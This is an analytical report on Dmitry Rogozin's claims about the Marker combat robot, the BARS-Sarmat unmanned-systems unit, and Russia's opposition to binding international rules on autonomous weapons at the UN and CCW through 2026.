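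On 2 February Rogozin wrote on Telegram that the first four robots had arrived on schedule. His team was starting to load target images, work out how the robots should fight as a group, and install "powerful anti-tank weapons", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Former head of Russian Space Corporation sends Russian combat "robots" to Donbas* (2023). So the robots didn't yet have the images or weapons that his claims the previous week depended on.

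### How Marker would find and attack a tank

The Defense Post's *Russia Readying Tank-Killing Robots for Donbas, Claims Former Space Chief* outlines the mechanism. The catalogue is first filled with pictures of Abrams and Leopard tanks. Marker's cameras work in both visible light and infrared, and a tank looks different in each, so the catalogue would need both kinds of picture, taken from many angles and distances. On the battlefield, the cameras scan the ground and software compares the images with what it has stored or learned. If the match is good enough, the software labels the object as a target, the sensor unit locks on and follows it, and the weapons turn towards it and fire. Alexei Bogdanov, who led the Marker project at Android Technology, told TASS that the sensors and the weapons on either side of them have separate drives, which would let the robot attack several targets at once.

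Neural networks usually learn to recognise objects from examples rather than looking them up in a catalogue. Engineers train a network on many labelled pictures, and it then scores how likely a new object is to be, say, a Leopard. Rogozin did not explain which method Marker used, and he published no figures for how many images it had, how often it recognised a tank correctly, or how often it mistook something else for one. Camouflage nets, smoke, mud and damage all change a tank's appearance. Abrams and Leopards were easier to identify as enemy tanks because only Ukraine was getting them. Both armies used tanks of Soviet design, so a robot could not tell friend from enemy by the shape of those tanks.

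Rogozin also did not say what role a person would have in operating the Marker. Bendett described three possibilities: remote control throughout, autonomous driving with a human in the loop for each attack, or a Marker that chose its own targets with a human on the loop. Taken literally, "automatically detect and hit" describes an autonomous weapon. Bendett told Popular Science that remote control was likely because the Russians would want to avoid losing the vehicles.

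The anti-tank weapons were another weak point. The version Army Recognition describes carried four RPG-26 launchers, whose unguided rockets have an effective range of about 250 metres. A robot that close to a Leopard would be within range of nearly every weapon the tank and its escort carried. Guided missiles, which Rogozin said he planned to test, would solve the range problem, but Bendett found it difficult to confirm that he had them ready.

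### Which uses were plausible

Bendett took the reconnaissance version seriously. The Russian army had long complained that it couldn't see well enough 10 to 20 kilometres ahead, and a Marker parked behind a wall with its drone on a cable would help with that. He also thought a dug-in Marker could serve as a fixed firing point. The Defence Ministry's review of the Uran-9's failure in Syria had implied a similar use for that vehicle. The Marker's rotary gun might be useful against small drones.

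He said the duel with Western tanks sounded like "more PR than a realistic tactic". Tanks advance with infantry, drones and aircraft, all of which would be hunting for a vehicle like Marker. Ukrainian drones watched the front so closely that a safe test would have to take place far behind it. If a robot breaks down under fire, either the army abandons it or soldiers go out to fetch it, and "that negates the whole purpose", Bendett told Hauptman. An army with hundreds of robots could accept losing one, but Russia had only five.

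Russia was developing heavier unmanned vehicles, such as the Shturm, built on a T-72 tank chassis, but there was no news of any of them in combat. The only ground robots the army used in the Donbas were a few remote-controlled mine-clearers. Bendett said Marker's appearance reflected "a crafty former bureaucrat with the right connections" more than a Defence Ministry trial. This seems right, but testing Marker could still be worthwhile because it was a test bed, and Bendett allowed that even mild success in reconnaissance could open the way for other vehicles. He told The Debrief that Android Technology seemed willing to lose most of its Markers in Ukraine, which suggests that the company expected to learn something from the attempt.

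### What happened to the four vehicles

Ukraine disputed that the robots had arrived. Its National Resistance Center, a government body, claimed that the video showed a garage near a Southern Federal University building in Taganrog, a Russian city close to the border with the occupied Donetsk region. It called the deployment a fantasy meant to raise Russian morale. Espreso's *Russian statements on Marker combat robots in Donbas refuted* (2023) carried the denial on 4 February. If the center identified the location correctly, Rogozin's announcement was false or premature on 2 February, but the robots could have crossed the border later. Bendett, writing on 10 February, treated the delivery as real and saw signs that Rogozin planned a controlled test first and would send the robots to the front if it went well.

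There is no public confirmation that a Marker ever fought. The Center for Journalist Investigations reviewed the Tsar's Wolves' equipment later in 2023 and found three attack drones, a small reconnaissance drone called Matryoshka, an interceptor called Archangel and a drone called Storm, but it did not mention Marker. This is only weak evidence that Marker wasn't used, because the investigators relied largely on what Rogozin and his group chose to publish. But Rogozin eagerly publicised his machines, and he would probably have publicised a robot that had destroyed a Leopard. Most likely, Marker did at most some trials behind the lines.

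### BARS-Sarmat

The Tsar's Wolves also lost much of their military side. In a follow-up investigation, *Russian «Senator» Rogozin Combined Remnants of PMC Bears, Tsar Wolves, Wagner*, the Center concluded that the Defence Ministry had taken the BARS detachments away from Rogozin after heavy losses in the Zaporizhzhia region and put them firmly under the 58th Army. It inferred this partly because their commanders no longer mentioned him in interviews. By then Rogozin represented the occupied part of that region in the upper house of the Russian parliament.

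Rogozin got a new unit in August 2024, when he announced that the General Staff had ordered the creation of Russia's first volunteer detachment for robotic systems. It was numbered BARS-37 and named Sarmat, after his call sign. The unit came under the Airborne Troops, which gave Rogozin the official place in the military that the Tsar's Wolves had lacked. BARS-Sarmat was to test new weapons in combat, develop and make its own, train drone operators, and capture Western equipment for study. Rogozin could recommend weapons but still couldn't buy them for the army. According to him, soldiers try out a product at the front, the unit writes a technical conclusion, and the defence and industry ministries decide what to do with it.

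By November 2024 the unit had grown by taking in people from the Tsar's Wolves, the remnants of Wagner, a mercenary group called the Bears and a network of drone schools called Archangel. Recruiters looked for engineers and operators of air, ground and water drones, and promised recruits that they would not have to serve in trenches or take part in assaults. The arms maker Kalashnikov trained the first operators. Most of the equipment the Center describes flies or jams radio signals, including Storm, which by then could carry three kilograms.

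On 16 February 2026 Rogozin announced a larger role for BARS-Sarmat, which had become a special-purpose centre for unmanned systems. It would test new equipment and new ways of using it for the Russian forces as a whole. 112.ua's *Russia's New Drone Units*, a Ukrainian summary of a report by TSN, describes a focus on units operating drones up to 30–35 kilometres behind the front lines. Russia had also adapted the Gerbera, a cheap drone with a range of up to 640 kilometres, to carry small attack drones that pilots steer by camera. The same report mentions a new military speciality, the "soldier-technologist", who manages such systems.

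Rogozin's public appearances now covered stopping drones as well as launching them. On 13 July 2026 he showed how his centre shot down long-range Ukrainian drones, which the Russian news site Bloknot described as equipped with AI. Three weeks earlier the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, had said that the armed forces were actively introducing AI and robotic systems, according to the newspaper Argumenty i Fakty.

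### Simpler robots in larger numbers

BARS-Sarmat builds ground robots, but for less ambitious jobs than Marker was meant to do. In October 2026 Maxim Vasyunov of the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta visited the unit's engineering detachment, named after the Soviet defence minister Dmitry Ustinov. Artillerymen from the Luhansk front had told the engineers that they could not bring a rocket launcher out to fire without losing people. The engineers designed a tracked robot for the job and had it working about a month after finishing the drawings. More than fifteen were at the front by the time of the visit. Other robots carry up to 90 kilograms of ammunition, food and drinking water across the water to troops on the Dnieper islands near Kherson. Six damaged robots were in the workshop awaiting repair.

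These figures come from one side, in a newspaper the Russian government owns, but they are small enough to be believable. If they are right, one detachment's improvised design outnumbers all the Markers ever built by three to one. Speed is part of the appeal of such designs. The detachment's deputy commander for armaments, call sign K-5, told Vasyunov that an invention reaches the front within a month, while an institute would need about eight years.

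A week earlier, Amir Mingaliev made a much larger claim in the same newspaper. His article *«Железные пехотинцы»* (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, 2026) says that ground robots carry out up to 90% of supply tasks on some sectors of the front. It doesn't name the sectors, and 90% is a maximum, so the figure doesn't show what share of all Russian supplies travels by robot. K-5's experience suggests a lower figure for the army as a whole. He said that officials had more or less understood drones in the air, but "still don't believe" in using robots on the ground en masse. Both men could be right if a few hard-pressed sectors rely heavily on robots and the rest hardly use them.

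People still control most of what these machines do. According to Mingaliev, operators steer them over radio, a mobile phone network or a fibre-optic cable. The cable avoids the signal loss that crippled the Uran-9 in Syria, since buildings don't block it and jammers can't reach it, although it can snag or break. If the link fails, the newer robots can drive back to a set point or continue along a preprogrammed route. They are much less autonomous than Marker, which can find its own way through a forest, but they can do enough to carry ammunition along a known track.

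Marker also had a cargo version, but there were only five vehicles, so losing one would have cut the fleet by a fifth. Losses are routine on supply runs under drones. K-5 told Vasyunov that Ukrainian drones spot and hit his delivery robots, and his answer was to design one that would travel at least 30 centimetres under water.

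## Rogozin's rhetoric and Russia's position on regulating autonomous weapons

While Rogozin promoted combat robots at home, Russian diplomats in Geneva and New York argued against new international rules for autonomous weapons. Since 2014, countries have discussed such rules mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

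### What treaty supporters want

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for a binding treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). A prohibition would ban some weapons altogether, such as those that nobody can control well enough to keep them from attacking civilians. A restriction would allow a weapon only under certain conditions, such as against tanks or for an hour within a marked area.

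In October 2023 Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly called for new law, and Guterres wanted states to agree a treaty by 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 non-governmental organisations. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) covered a renewed appeal this August. About 100 countries now back binding rules, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

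Meanwhile, in November 2023, the CCW's members had given a group of government experts a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Human Rights Watch (2024) pointed out that this did not commit anyone to negotiating a treaty, and complained that a few military powers had used the consensus rule to block a treaty.

The experts met for 30 days over three years and adopted their report on 4 September 2026. According to an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the Dutch chairman said the group had agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, the application of existing law to them, a requirement of human judgement and control, measures to reduce risks, and responsibility for what the weapons do. Austria's delegate welcomed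 the report but said that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

Before that final session, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, including 66 CCW members, ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Russia was willing to keep discussing it.

### Russia's case against new rules

Russia has set out its position in several UN statements and, most fully, in a June working paper on military AI (Russian Federation, 2026). In the paper, Russia objects, among other things, that even "AI" has no agreed definition and that discussing prohibitions before states have a common vocabulary "would be premature". The paper does not define autonomous weapons. In *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Vorontsov (2025) had asked for a definition that would be universal,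 allow for future technology and leave room for progress in peaceful robotics.

It is reasonable to want a precise definition, because a loose one could cover air defences that have fired automatically for decades, or miss the next generation of drones. But the lack of a definition was evidently not the main obstacle. In September Russia joined the consensus on the experts' description of lethal autonomous weapons, and a week later its delegate said that Russia's position on regulation "remains unchanged".

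Russia's main legal argument is that existing law is enough. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already requires precautions and forbids attacks that don't distinguish between soldiers and civilians, or that harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to check whether a new weapon would break these rules. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) concludes that the law "does not need to be modernized or adapted".

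Few treaty supporters would dispute that the law applies, but they are concerned about how states would apply it. Austria's delegate warned in September of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine the law. Russia's own paper partly supports this concern. In it, Russia acknowledges that states need a "unified and clear understanding" of how existing rules work in practice for military AI, but also stresses that Article 36 does not tell states how to conduct their reviews or oblige them to share the results. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a review took place or what it found.

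The humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons is that they may make fewer mistakes than people. Russia told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2024 that they could be much more effective than human operators and reduce "errors and miscalculations". In its 2026 paper, it also cited speed, better protection of civilians, and the replacement of soldiers in dangerous places. Rogozin also argued for replacing soldiers, but remotely controlled weapons can do that without autonomy.

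The claim about accuracy is more serious. If a machine could tell soldiers from civilians better than a frightened 19-year-old can, a blanket ban could lead to more deaths. But in its paper, Russia supports the claim with passages from a report by the UN Secretary-General and gives no test results. Accuracy also depends heavily on the task. Recognising a Leopard tank in open country is much easier than recognising a soldier who is trying to surrender. A treaty that restricted autonomous weapons rather than banning them could still permit a weapon that had proved accurate at a particular task.

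Russia also rejects some of the standards others want to use to judge such weapons. It considers ethics and human rights law unhelpful in the debate, and calls "reliability, explainability and traceability" subjective, non-legal categories. Yet in the same document it lists "increasing reliability" among the ways of keeping a weapon under human control. The two positions are compatible if each state judges reliability for itself, as Russia wants.

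### What Russia means by human control

Vorontsov called human control "an important limitation" on weapons that use AI. He added that states should choose its forms for themselves and that direct control should not be the only option. The 2026 working paper lists alternatives. A state can limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. It can make sure someone can intervene and switch the weapon off in time. It can also test the weapon "in real operational environment", train its users, and supervise how factories make and dispose of its parts.

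Many of these are sensible precautions, and a treaty could naturally include limits on targets, time and area. The disagreement is over who sets them and whether other states can enforce them. Russia presents them as possible methods from which each state can pick, which is a much looser standard than keeping a human "in the loop". A state could claim human control because it had tested a weapon thoroughly and trained its crew, even if nobody could stop the weapon after launch.

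Russia has a point that one form of control won't suit every weapon. A missile defence system may have only seconds to respond, and a person who has to approve each shot may just press the button every time. This is a good reason to have different rules for different weapons, but it doesn't mean that every army should write its own.

### The votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly can't impose a treaty, but no single country can block its resolutions, so treaty supporters have used it to show how much backing they have. Its disarmament committee votes on a draft each autumn before the full Assembly does. According to the United Nations record, Russia's delegate announced a vote against the first resolution on autonomous weapons when it came before the committee in 2023. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* reports that the full Assembly adopted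 it with 152 votes in favour.

In November 2024 the committee passed a second resolution by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. Russia again voted against. It objected mainly to the resolution's new consultations in New York, which it saw as an attempt to undermine the expert group in Geneva. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that the full Assembly adopted the text on 2 December by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions.

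The 2025 resolution called on CCW members to complete the experts' text "with a view to future negotiations". The committee approved it by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In December the full Assembly adopted it by 164 to 6, with China among the 7 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Russia, the United States, Israel, Belarus, Burundi and North Korea as the opponents.

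Russia also opposed a milder resolution on military AI in general, which mainly arranged informal exchanges of views in Geneva and passed by 167 to 5. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), Russia's delegate called it "unacceptable to exaggerate the risks" and accused the sponsors of promoting an exclusively Western approach. Russia's resistance therefore extends beyond a ban to UN discussions that it thinks start from the wrong premises or take place in the wrong forum.

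There is a serious argument for insisting that the subject stay in the CCW. The CCW includes the states that are developing these weapons, and a treaty without them would mostly bind countries that were never going to build any. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which states agreed on outside the CCW, is a discouraging precedent for the treaty's supporters. Russia never joined it, and in December 2025 cast the only vote against a resolution promoting it. But the CCW works by consensus, so the states with the most to lose from a treaty can also block one there, and as long as they do, keeping the subject in the CCW means having no treaty.

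### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed that negotiations begin.

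*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of the details are second-hand because much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. According to Løvold, a clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the key words were in square brackets, which usually means that delegations disagree about them. On Friday night supporters gave up the word "protocol", and then the commitment to a binding result.

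At about two on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said the head of the Russian delegation had claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

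The talks ended with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Any member can still veto the result, and whether it will be binding is undecided. Reuters also reported that Russian opposition had weakened the outcome, and that the United States and Israel were among the other opponents of binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the agreement a "significant achievement", according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

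Russia had asked in September for a new mandate under which the expert group would "remain a forum for discussions", and it got something close to that. The only real concession was the deadline, and Russia had also objected to "artificial deadlines" in 2024.

### Machines that decide and humans who keep control

The foreign ministry speaks for Russia in these talks, and Rogozin's years in government don't reveal what he thinks of a treaty. In 2016 he warned against leaving nuclear retaliation to a machine. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. Rogozin's warning was closer to the resolution than Russia's vote against it. The United States, Britain and France also voted no, so the vote doesn't show that Russia wants machines to launch its missiles.

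On conventional weapons, Rogozin seems at first to have promised machines that Russia's diplomats rule out. His posts about FEDOR and his claims about Marker both described machines that make their own decisions, while Russia's official position is that humans keep control.

Rogozin's rhetoric and Russia's position on regulating autonomous weapons are easier to reconcile than they look. Suppose a crew loads Marker's catalogue with pictures of Abrams and Leopard tanks, sends the robot to one stretch of the front for two hours, and keeps a switch that can turn it off. The crew has limited the targets, the area and the time, and it can intervene. This could well satisfy Russia's account of human control, although nobody approves the individual shots. The Uran manufacturer went further by promising to leave the final decision to humans, but Russia's diplomats have left themselves free to keep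 or drop that promise.

BARS-Sarmat's trials of new weapons at the front would fit one item on Russia's list of methods. Such tests can reveal faults, as the Uran-9's tests in Syria did. But a weapon that picks its own targets could pick the wrong one as early as its first combat test.

Russian ground robots are still mostly remote-controlled, whatever Rogozin or the diplomats would allow, but claims about drones go further. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) states that countries are already using weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The Associated Press more cautiously attributes to activists the claim that such drones have struck in "some select instances". It adds that there has been no widespread rollout, and it doesn't name a country or a model.

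Captured hardware could be more conclusive evidence than statements. A drone with a camera and a computer fast enough to run image-recognition software might be able to find targets itself, but many drones could use the same equipment just to follow a target that a pilot has already marked, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link in the last seconds of an attack. Confirming that a drone searches for targets itself would require examining its software. If it did and also had no radio link, nobody could have approved its choice of target or called off the attack.

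Official claims rarely include such details. In 2025, for example, Vorontsov counted Russia among the "major developers of weapons systems with the use of AI," but the phrase could describe anything from a drone that finds its own targets to software that steadies a gunner's sights.
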